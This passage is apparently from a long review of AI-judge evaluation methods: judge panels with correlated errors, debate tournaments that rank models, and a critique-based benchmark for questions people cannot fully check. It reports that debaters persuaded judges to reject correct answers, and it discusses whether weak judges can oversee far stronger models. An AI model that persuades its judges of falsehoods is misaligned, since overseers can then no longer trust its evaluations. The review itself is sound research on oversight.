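| Three mixed judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven mixed judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Carro and colleagues suggest that false views may be more persuasive than true ones in uniform panels, or that the judges with false beliefs held them more firmly. But in their main tests of three-judge panels, the difference between right and wrong minorities was not significant. The evidence for a difference between uniform and mixed panels is stronger, at least with seven judges (p < 0.001).

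Smaller models commonly give way to a majority. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), a model answered alongside seven others, some of which opposed a wrong answer. The smallest models went along with the wrong answer 25.2% of the time when two of the others opposed it and 3.5% when four did. A model that follows the majority will correct its own mistakes only when most of the panel is right.

Mixed panels became more accurate after discussion. With seven judges, accuracy fell from 61.3% before the debate to 58.3% after it, then rose to 64.3% after the discussion (p = 0.006 for the rise). The whole procedure therefore added only three points. The researchers varied the models and the personas together, so they cannot say which caused the improvement.

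Discussion may matter less than collecting several opinions. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), panels of models looked for flawed steps in a chain of reasoning. Most of the benefit came from combining the flaws each model found. Discussion improved on this in four of the six panels and did worse in the other two.

Different models still share many of their mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent votes a panel is worth. If k judges have an average correlation of r between their errors, the number is

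k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

On a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, nine models from seven developers had an average correlation of 0.39 with one another, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the equivalent above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates as the panel's members would have reached about 94%.

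The correlation varies between panels. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts it at 0.21 for ten open models comparing pairs of answers, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent votes. Copies of a single model add much less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), going from one copy of a small Qwen model to five raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

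## Ranking models by having them debate

Some researchers use debates to rank the models that take part. Two models argue, a judge picks the winner, and the researchers turn the results of many debates into a ranking, often with Bradley-Terry or Elo ratings. These tournaments can reuse old questions, and they have no maximum score for a model to reach. But win counts don't distinguish between winning by being right and winning by being persuasive.

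### Twenty-five topics, each debated twice

*Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates* (Moniri, Hassani and Dobriban, 2024) ranked nine models, all now obsolete, by having them debate 25 topics. Most topics were matters of opinion, such as whether to ban bottled water, but one was whether Santa Claus exists. The first model made its case, the second rebutted it and argued for the other side, and then each spoke once more. GPT-4 read the transcript, gave each side a score from 1 to 10 and named a winner.

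Each pair of models debated every topic twice and swapped sides the second time. To win a topic, a model had to win both debates, or win one and tie the other. Without the swap, a model's rank would have depended on which sides it drew, because some sides are much easier to argue. When Llama-2-7b debated a copy of itself, the same side won both debates on 24 of the 25 topics.

With the swap, similar models mostly draw. Llama-2-13b beat Llama-2-7b on six topics and drew on the other 19. Llama-2-70b beat Mixtral 8x7B on two topics, lost on one and drew on 22, which is little evidence that either is better.

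The final ranking was close to that of Chatbot Arena, which is based on people's votes. The two rankings differed on the order of only 3 of the 36 pairs of models (a normalised Kendall distance of 0.083). Three student volunteers each judged 50 debates between two Llama models and agreed with GPT-4 81.3% of the time. Some of that agreement may reflect the topics rather than the models, since one side often wins whichever model argues it.

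GPT-4 came first in the tournament it judged. Llama-3-70b, judging Llama-2-13b's debates, also preferred GPT-4 to Llama-2-13b, by 21 topics to none, so GPT-4's favouritism towards itself can't be the whole explanation. But Moniri and colleagues did not use a second judge for GPT-4's debates with its closer rivals. The two judges disagreed about one of Llama-2-13b's eight opponents, Mixtral, which won by five topics to none according to GPT-4 but lost by eight to four according to Llama-3-70b.

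### What the judge's criteria reward

The prompt listed seven criteria for the judge: clarity, factuality and use of evidence, rebuttals, logical consistency, persuasiveness and impact, conciseness, and coherence. Only factuality clearly requires checking a speech against the world outside the debate. Persuasiveness is a separate criterion, and the prompt gave no weights, so nobody can tell how much of a score of 8 was for being right.

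Suppose one debater invents a statistic and explains it clearly, while the other gives the true figure in a muddled paragraph. A judge that can't check either figure will rate the first debater higher on clarity, coherence and persuasiveness. It may even rate the first higher on factuality, because a precise number looks like evidence. When Moniri and colleagues asked GPT-4 to give the main reason for its verdicts, it most often named clarity and coherence.

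They acknowledge that a weak judge rewards whichever model convinces it. They reply that people voting on Chatbot Arena do the same, and that users want a chatbot to be persuasive in everyday conversation. This is a reasonable defence if the aim is to predict which models people will like. But it makes agreement with Chatbot Arena poor evidence that the debates measure correctness, because both rankings may reward the same style.

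An AI judge's preferences can also change a ranking when there is no debate. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), the model Yi-Large ranked first when an AI judge compared models' answers in pairs, but sixth in human votes adjusted for style. Correcting the AI judge's verdicts for answer length moved it to fourth.

### Giving one side the official answer

In *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need*, Cao and Zhao (2025) tried to base debates on questions with known answers. They took 50 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and removed the wrong options. One model, the defender, received the official answer. The other, the questioner, was told that this answer was wrong and had to propose and defend an alternative. GPT-4o judged without knowing which answer was official. From the second round on, it could pick a winner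 or ask for another round. If it had not picked a winner after five rounds, the defender won.

Every pair of the eleven models debated every question twice, swapping roles the second time, for 5,500 debates in all. Each model took part in 1,000.

| | Questions answered correctly alone | Debates won out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 74% | 759 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80% | 718 |
| Mistral Large | 70% | 636 |
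| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 60% | 621 |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 581 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 564 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 38% | 395 |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 56% | 385 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 348 |
| GPT-3.5 | 48% | 263 |
| Mistral 7B | 34% | 230 |

The two rankings are similar (rank correlation 0.89). The largest exception is Mixtral 8×7B, which was second from last on the questions but seventh in the debates. With only 50 questions, some of these differences are probably due to chance. Cao and Zhao attribute Claude 3.5 Haiku's higher place in the debates to better argumentation, but more persuasive wrong arguments would have had the same effect.

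They also point out that the results were consistent, with only one slight case among the eleven models where A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. A new model could therefore be ranked by having it debate a few well-chosen opponents. But consistency doesn't show what the ranking measures. If the judge always chose the longer speech, and each model wrote speeches of its own fixed length, the ranking would be perfectly consistent too.

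### A perfect judge would produce no ranking

If the judge always recognised the correct answer, the defender would win every debate. Each model defends in half of its debates, so all eleven would finish with 500 wins. The totals can differ only if the judge sometimes chooses the questioner's answer, which is wrong unless the answer key is mistaken.

GPT-4o, the judge, often chose the answer opposing the official one. When Mistral 7B defended the official answer against DeepSeek V3, it won only 10% of the debates. Cao and Zhao take this as a sign that their method identifies the more competent model, but it also means that DeepSeek persuaded the judge to reject the official answer 90% of the time. In the debates between DeepSeek and Llama 3.1 8B, the published win rates imply that GPT-4o chose the official answer only 55% of the time, compared with 72% when it answered the questions itself.

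The judge's instructions help explain this. GPT-4o had to decide only who had argued more convincingly, and its prompt included the line "You do not need to determine the correct answer yourself". Moniri and colleagues' prompt covered factuality as well as persuasiveness.

Cao and Zhao reply that rhetoric without substance stops working as questions get harder. But DeepSeek's success with wrong answers on a fairly hard test suggests that it can still work, at least with this judge and prompt.

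### What the safeguards repair

Swapping sides removes the advantage of arguing the easier side and, in this benchmark, of having the official answer. It doesn't remove the advantage of a style the judge prefers, because a model keeps its style when it switches sides.

Assigning one debater the official answer ensures that the two debaters are never both wrong. This helps because Elasky and Nakasako found that debate made it harder for a judge to notice when both were wrong. Knowing the answer also lets researchers count how often the correct answer wins, but a ranking by total wins gives equal credit for successfully defending the correct answer and for defeating it.

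Researchers could report wins in defence separately from other wins. When Cao and Zhao counted only wins in defence, the top nine places did not change. But even these wins depend on how well a model persuades the judge, because every defender is given the official answer.

*When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025) proposes a more direct measure of the problem. One model explains the correct answer in neutral language, and another argues persuasively for a false one. The score is how often an AI judge picks the false answer, with confident mistakes counting more. If rankings were published with a score like this, readers could use it to decide how far to trust the judge.

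### A model trained on the test questions

Cao and Zhao fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the 50 test questions, which raised its accuracy from 50% to 82%, higher than any of the eleven models in the tournament. In debates it did no better than before:

| | Wins against the original Llama | Wins against DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3.1 8B | 50% (by definition) | 17% |
| Fine-tuned version | 46% | 16% |

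They conclude that debate exposes shallow memorisation, but the fine-tuned model did not do measurably worse, since 46 wins in 100 debates is well within chance of 50. As expected, memorised answers did not help, because the defender receives the answer anyway and the questioner has to argue against it. The test does show that a model can't climb this ranking just by memorising the answer key, which is a clear advantage over the original multiple-choice test. But a user who saw only the debate results would not learn that the model had memorised anything.

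### Seven judges

Cao and Zhao then had seven models judge separate tournaments between the same four debaters. Each debater took part in 300 debates per judge, and the table shows how many it won.

| Judge | Mistral Large | GPT-4o mini | Mixtral 8×7B | Mistral 7B | Gap between first and last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 209 | 176 | 122 | 93 | 116 |
| GPT-4o | 215 | 191 | 126 | 68 | 147 |
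| GPT-4o mini | 233 | 192 | 114 | 61 | 172 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 202 | 190 | 127 | 81 | 121 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 167 | 162 | 144 | 127 | 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 169 | 167 | 147 | 117 | 52 |
| Mistral 7B | 150 | 151 | 150 | 149 | 2 |

Six judges ranked the debaters in the same order, but the two Llama judges separated them much less clearly. The top debater had five more wins than the second under one Llama judge and two more under the other, differences that could easily be due to chance.

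Mistral 7B, the weakest judge, produced no ranking of the debaters. It repeatedly failed to give its verdict in the required format, and the software then recorded a win for the defender by default. Its recorded verdicts therefore almost always favoured the official answer. A perfect judge would also favour the official answer, and so would produce no ranking either.

Agreement among the other six shows that they find similar arguments convincing, but they could all be wrong. In *DS@GT ARC at Touché*, a 2026 study of AI judges in a debate competition, the judges often agreed strongly, partly because they came from the same model families. Accuracy estimates based on their agreement did not reliably match the official scores. The largest gap was on "quality", the philosopher Paul Grice's rule that speakers should say only what they believe and have evidence for.

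### Other tournaments

Some later tournaments measure persuasiveness and correctness separately. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, for example, measures both how often a debater wins and how often the judge is right. It also uses the Swiss system from chess, which pairs players with similar results. With 64 debaters, this takes six rounds and 192 matches, compared with 2,016 matches if every debater faced every other.

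In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment*, models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. This is another reason to have each model argue both sides. The questions were subjective, so the experiment could not measure whether the judge was right.

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, asked ten models to estimate their chances of winning during 60 policy debates. Average confidence rose from 73% after the opening speeches to 83% after the closing ones, and in 61.7% of the debates both sides put their chances at 75% or more. Even models that debated copies of themselves, and were told that their chance was 50%, ended at 57% on average. Debaters' estimates of who is winning therefore can't replace a judge's decision.

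A tournament also needs opponents that can challenge the models being ranked. *Social Reasoning in Machines*, a benchmark from May 2026, tests models against critics of different sizes and from different developers, because its experiments showed that an adversarial format alone does not put enough pressure on a model. *The Token Games*, published in February 2026, ranks models by puzzle duels that don't involve persuasion.

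### Could a weak judge rank superhuman models?

Cao and Zhao claim that their method could assess even superintelligent models, because weak judges can rank stronger debaters and the scale has no upper limit. Their evidence covers a much smaller gap between judge and debater. In the test with seven judges, the best debater answered 70% of the questions correctly, and the least accurate judge that produced a ranking, Mixtral 8×7B, answered 38%. Even at this smaller gap, some judges separated the debaters poorly. The top debater had 147 more wins than the bottom one with GPT-4o as judge, but only 40 more with Llama 3.1 8B. If the debaters were far more capable than the judge, the differences in wins might disappear or depend on what that judge finds convincing.

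Khan and colleagues found that weaker judges can assess stronger debaters, but those judges were given verified quotations from a story they could not see. In Kenton and colleagues' study, debate did not consistently help judges who could see the whole problem.

A scale without an upper limit is no help if it measures the wrong thing. AI systems are already more persuasive than human experts, according to Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026). If two models can both talk a judge into a false answer, a tournament can still give the higher rating to the one that does it more often.

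Researchers could test the claim on questions with known answers by keeping a weak judge fixed and using increasingly strong debaters. The ranking would have to keep matching the debaters' accuracy on questions the judge can't answer, even when a less accurate model is more persuasive. Cao and Zhao's seven-judge experiment did not test this, because the four debaters ranked in the same order by wins as by accuracy.

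## Scoring answers by whether they survive criticism

Evaluators need an answer key to check whether the winners of a debate tournament were right. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, for questions so hard that nobody can supply a reliable key. Models write the questions, answer them and look for errors in one another's answers. An answer counts as correct unless a critic points to a specific error and a judge with limited resources confirms it.

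The lay summary of *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* compares this scoring method to a courtroom. An answer can survive criticism and still be wrong, just as an acquittal doesn't prove innocence.

Marro and colleagues accept this weakness and argue that no stronger guarantee is available when people can't check whole answers. They add that ordinary benchmarks are imperfect too. FrontierMath, for example, has many faulty problems.

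### From a question to a verdict

The protocol has six steps:

1. A model writes a question and its own answer.
2. All the other models look for faults in both. If the judge upholds even one criticism, the protocol drops the question.
3. The other models answer each question that survives. A model that produces no answer loses.
4. The question writer either accepts each reply or names a specific error in it.
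5. The two models may debate the alleged error for up to five turns each, and either can concede early.
6. The models not involved in the dispute vote on the claim. If they all agree, their verdict stands, and otherwise a person decides.

In one published case, an answer gave a formula for the trace norm of an operator, one measure of the operator's size. The question writer objected that the formula was for a different measure, the Hilbert–Schmidt norm. Suppose an operator stretches vectors by a factor of 3 in one direction and 4 in another. Its trace norm is 3 + 4 = 7, but the answer's formula gives √(3² + 4²) = 5. A judge who knows the definition can confirm the error without reading the rest of the answer.

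The answering model conceded, and five models voted to uphold the claim. GPT-3.5 voted to reject it, although it wrote in its explanation that the criticism was valid. This split the vote, and the case went to a person.

Critics can make three kinds of claim about a reply or a question:

| Claim | What the critic must show | Result if the judge upholds it |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | A specific error, such as a counterexample or a contradiction | The question writer wins |
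| Obscure | A gap that prevents checking, such as a major step with no justification | The question writer wins |
| Ill-posed | A fault in the question, such as two readings with different answers | The protocol drops the question and nobody wins |

If the judge rejects the claim, the answering model wins. Under the rule on obscurity, a correct answer can lose for skipping a major step, so the scores depend on clarity as well as correctness. Without this rule, a model could hide an error by compressing the argument until nobody could check it. The rule on ill-posed questions stops a model from winning by asking something unanswerable.

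A critic also has to name the right error. If the judges think an answer is wrong for a different reason than the one the critic gave, they reject the critic's claim and the answer counts as correct.

### The scoring formula

The scoring extends the Bradley-Terry model from contests between two models to contests between a model and a question:

P(answer survives) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β − α − δ)))

β is the strength of the answering model, α is the strength of the question writer, and δ is how much harder the question is than the writer's usual ones. If β = 1.5, α = 0.5 and δ = 0.3, then β − α − δ = 0.7 and the answer has a 67% chance of surviving. A weaker model with β = 0.5 would have a 43% chance on the same question. The fitting procedure estimates δ from which models fail, so nobody has to label the questions as easy or hard.

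The writer's strength, α, combines skill at writing hard questions with skill at finding errors in the replies. When a reply survives, the result is the same whether the question was easy or the writer missed an error. Marro and colleagues suggest that comparing several critics' verdicts on one answer could partly separate the two skills, but they leave this to future work.

### Eight models and 352 questions

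Marro and colleagues tested eight models. Four were among the best at the end of 2025 (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale), and four were much weaker (Llama 4 Maverick, Phi-4, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5). Each model wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, and the other seven models attempted every question, which produced 352 questions and 2,464 answers.

The models had up to five attempts to write a valid question in each area. The four stronger models always succeeded, but GPT-3.5 succeeded in only 8 of the 44 areas. In total, 271 questions survived, which left 1,897 results to score:

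| Result | Number | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave no answer | 78 | Question writer |
| The question writer accepted the answer | 1,201 | Answering model |
| The panel upheld the writer's claim | 566 | Question writer |
| The panel rejected the writer's claim | 10 | Answering model |
| A person decided | 42 | 27 for the writer, 15 for the answering model |

(The paper says that 44 claims went to people, but its other totals leave room for only 42. The split between 27 and 15 also follows from those totals.)

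The human judges had a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science and could use any tool, including language models. They decided 186 claims, including disputes about the questions and claims from an earlier round of tests, in about 90 hours, or roughly half an hour each. But people decided only 2% of the scored results. For 63% of those results, an answer counted as correct because the model that wrote the question raised no objection.

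For some later checks, Marro and colleagues used a stronger model, GPT-5.4, in place of ground truth. It judged as correct 97% to 99% of the answers from the four stronger models, compared with 16% to 45% for the weaker four.

### Why high correlations come easily

The ratings for answering correlated well with scores on three mathematics competitions from 2025. The rank correlation was 0.85 for AIME, 0.83 for BRUMO and 0.82 for HMMT.

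These correlations are less impressive than they look because half the models were far weaker than the rest. On AIME, the four stronger models scored between 89% and 96%, and the four weaker ones between 6% and 20%. Almost any mathematics test would separate the two groups. A test that separated them but ordered the models within each group at random would still have a rank correlation of 0.76 with the competitions, on average.

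The protocol agreed only weakly with the competitions on the order of models of similar strength. Based on an estimate from Kendall's τ, another measure in the paper, the protocol put about 61% to 66% of the pairs within the two groups in the same order as the competitions did, where chance would give 50%. Imprecise competition scores may partly explain this, since three of the four stronger models were within one percentage point of each other on AIME, with margins of error of about four points.

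Marro and colleagues also fitted the ratings to four fifths of the questions and used them to predict the results on the remaining fifth. The predictions were right 92% of the time, compared with 65% for always predicting that the answer would survive. The gap between the stronger and weaker models accounts for much of this improvement as well. Based on GPT-5.4's estimates of how many answers were correct, predicting success for every stronger model and failure for every weaker one would be right about 82% of the time. The ratings therefore seem to add perhaps ten percentage points of accuracy beyond that.

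The models' ranking also changed little when the researchers altered the prompts. In that test, only two models wrote questions, and GPT-5.4 was the only judge.

### Can GPT-3.5 judge GPT-5.2?

The method is meant for a future in which people are weaker than the models they judge. To imitate this, Marro and colleagues had each of the eight models replace the human judges. The rankings of models by how well they answered hardly changed, with rank correlations of 0.98 or 1. With eight models, 0.98 means two neighbours in the ranking swapped places.

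Marro and colleagues conclude on the project's website that if GPT-3.5 can benchmark GPT-5.2, human mathematicians can benchmark the next generation of models. They are building a larger mathematics benchmark with the same method.

The experiment gives only weak support for this conclusion. If the substitute judges decided only the claims that had gone to people, they could affect at most 42 of the 1,897 results, so even a poor judge would leave the ranking mostly intact.

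Most of the claims were also easy to judge. The panel and the human judges together upheld 593 of 618 claims, so a judge that upheld every claim without reading it would have agreed with them 96% of the time. The prompts may have contributed to this high rate by telling the judge models that a concession confirms the criticism, which would make a model that gives in too readily lose even when its answer is right.

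The experiment also included very few errors by strong models. GPT-5.4's estimates imply that about 690 of the scored answers were wrong, and only about 23 of these came from the four stronger models. GPT-5.2 gave about six wrong answers. The results therefore mostly show that weak judges can recognise weak models' mistakes after a stronger model has pointed them out.

Marro and colleagues found more evidence that criticism is easier than answering. GPT-5.4 judged only 16% of GPT-3.5's answers correct, but it agreed with 95% of GPT-3.5's critiques. For all eight models, agreement was between 88% and 96%.

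These figures probably leave out the errors that critics missed. The published F1 scores almost exactly match what the agreement rates would give if the check had covered only cases where the critic alleged an error. A critic that reported one obvious mistake and overlooked 99 others would then have perfect agreement. The figures would show that the models' objections are usually sound, but not that the models find most errors.

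### Errors that no critic reports

Whether an answer survives depends on its critics, and Marro and colleagues acknowledge that a better critic may later refute an answer that survives today. In their experiment, each reply faced only one critic, so a wrong answer could pass if that model missed the error.

More critics would catch more errors, but only errors that at least one of them can detect. Suppose each critic misses half of all errors. If seven critics miss errors independently, all seven will miss fewer than 1% of errors. But if no model can detect 20% of errors, at least that share will get through, however many critics there are.

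Research on other tasks suggests that models share many of their errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected from random choice among the wrong answers. The more accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

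*Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports a similar pattern among newer models that judged which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Two independent judges that are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong on about 0.6% of questions, and at 7.7 times that rate, both would be wrong on about 5%.

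Different kinds of AI judge can also make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and decision models, despite their different designs. But in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the leading models shared few errors with smaller open models (an average correlation of 0.07). Adding a weaker critic could therefore help if it is good enough to find errors that the stronger ones miss.

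Marro and colleagues looked for undetected errors by comparing answers to the same question that had survived criticism. If two contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. GPT-5.4 found contradictions in 160 of 3,779 pairs, or 4.2%. The rate was 14.5% to 18.3% for pairs with an answer by GPT-3.5, and at most 0.4% for pairs among the four stronger models.

They take this as a sign that fewer errors will survive as critics improve. But they grouped the pairs by which model answered, not by which model criticised. The same question writer usually criticised both answers in a pair, so the low rate among stronger models may only mean that those models made fewer errors. The test also can't detect an error that two models share, because their answers agree.

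The comparison relies on GPT-5.4, which can be wrong. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on ten invalid and eleven valid proofs of research-level results. Over three runs, it failed on an average of 2.3 of the invalid proofs and 2.7 of the valid ones.

GPT-5.4 was probably more reliable on Marro and colleagues' questions, many of which were closer to course exercises, such as finding the singular points and genus of the curve y³ = x⁵ − x⁴. The experiment therefore tested the method mainly on questions that mathematicians can answer, rather than on the ones it is meant for.

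Kim, Garg and colleagues demonstrated another drawback of using a model as the answer key. The model gives weaker models too much credit when they share its errors, and marks better ones down when they are right and it is wrong.

The totals are somewhat reassuring. GPT-5.4's estimates imply that about 1,200 of the scored answers were correct, and 1,226 survived. However, the totals would also match if the number of wrong answers that survived roughly equaled the number of correct answers that did not survive.

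More recent models still miss errors in research mathematics, even after repeated checks. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes an early draft of an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture in number theory. Twelve rounds of checks with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error. OSVerify, a system in which one agent proposes errors and another tests whether they are real, then found an error that affected three places in the proof.

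OSVerify ran on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so how a critic searches can matter as much as which model it uses. The comparison is not neutral, because Liu is an author of the proof and presents OSVerify as one of his group's own systems. But it shows that an error can remain after twelve checks that raise no objection.

Liu also reports that OSVerify found a significant mistake in each of eleven preprints from OpenAI. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after revision. So showing a real error in an argument may refute one step without refuting the conclusion. Under Marro and colleagues' rules, an answer with a substantive error loses even if its conclusion is true.

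### Where short witnesses exist

The method works best where a wrong answer can usually be refuted with a short piece of evidence that the judge can check from a small part of the answer. Mathematics has many such refutations. For example, the claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime fails at n = 40, where the result is 1,681, or 41 × 41. Marro and colleagues also mention algebra mistakes, failed software tests and contradictions within an answer.

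In programming, the witness is an input on which the program gives the wrong output. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025) tests whether models can produce such inputs for incorrect programs. To check an input, software runs the incorrect program and a correct one on it and compares the outputs. If nobody has a correct program, the judge has to work out the right output from the problem description, which may be difficult.

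It is harder to refute a claim that something exists with one short piece of evidence. If a model provides a timetable to show that one without conflicts exists, a critic can point to a conflict in it. If the model only gives an argument that such a timetable exists, finding one timetable with a conflict doesn't refute the claim. The critic has to find a flaw in the argument or rule out every possible timetable.

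Some questions have no agreed standard of error. Marro and colleagues say it is an open question whether their method could work for ethics, creative writing or policy analysis. A critic can show that a policy paper misquotes a statistic, but has no agreed way to show that the policy gives too much weight to economic growth.

Even in mathematics, a small excerpt may not reveal an error. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that every step of a proof after one false assertion can be valid. A judge who checks only whether each step follows from the previous one will find nothing wrong. To uphold a criticism of the assertion, the judge needs to know that it is false or see evidence against it. Sun found that GPT-5.4 had trouble with this kind of proof, in which false claims about unfamiliar mathematics looked rigorous.

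In Sun's alternative, an AI agent writes out each step of a proof in more detail and must support every outside theorem with a proof or a precise source. The agent rejects the proof if it finds a definite flaw or if it can't confirm one of the steps. It rejected all ten invalid proofs, while the simpler methods Sun tested rejected eight or nine.

The agent also rejected three of the eleven valid proofs. Two of these relied on an assumption that specialists normally make but the problem did not state. The error rates are uncertain because there were only 21 proofs, but the trade-off is clear. Sun's rule suits cases where accepting a false proof would be harmful. Marro and colleagues' rule accepts an unconfirmed step unless a critic objects, so it accepts more valid proofs but depends more on its critics.

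Formal proofs avoid this choice, because a program can check every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean. Marro and colleagues object that many problems are hard to translate, that the formal statement may be wrong, and that people would have to trust the AI if a proof was too long to read. The last objection is weak, because Lean's checker doesn't depend on the model that wrote the proof. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude in November 2026 is about 17 million lines long, according to Liu, and nobody needs to read them all to check the logic.

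People still have to check that the formal statement means what it should. OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, had a Lean certificate of about 230,000 lines. Liu reports that mathematicians disputed whether its formal statement matched the informal one. Lean cannot check this, but a critic could point to a condition missing from the formal statement, and a mathematician could check that objection without reading the proof.
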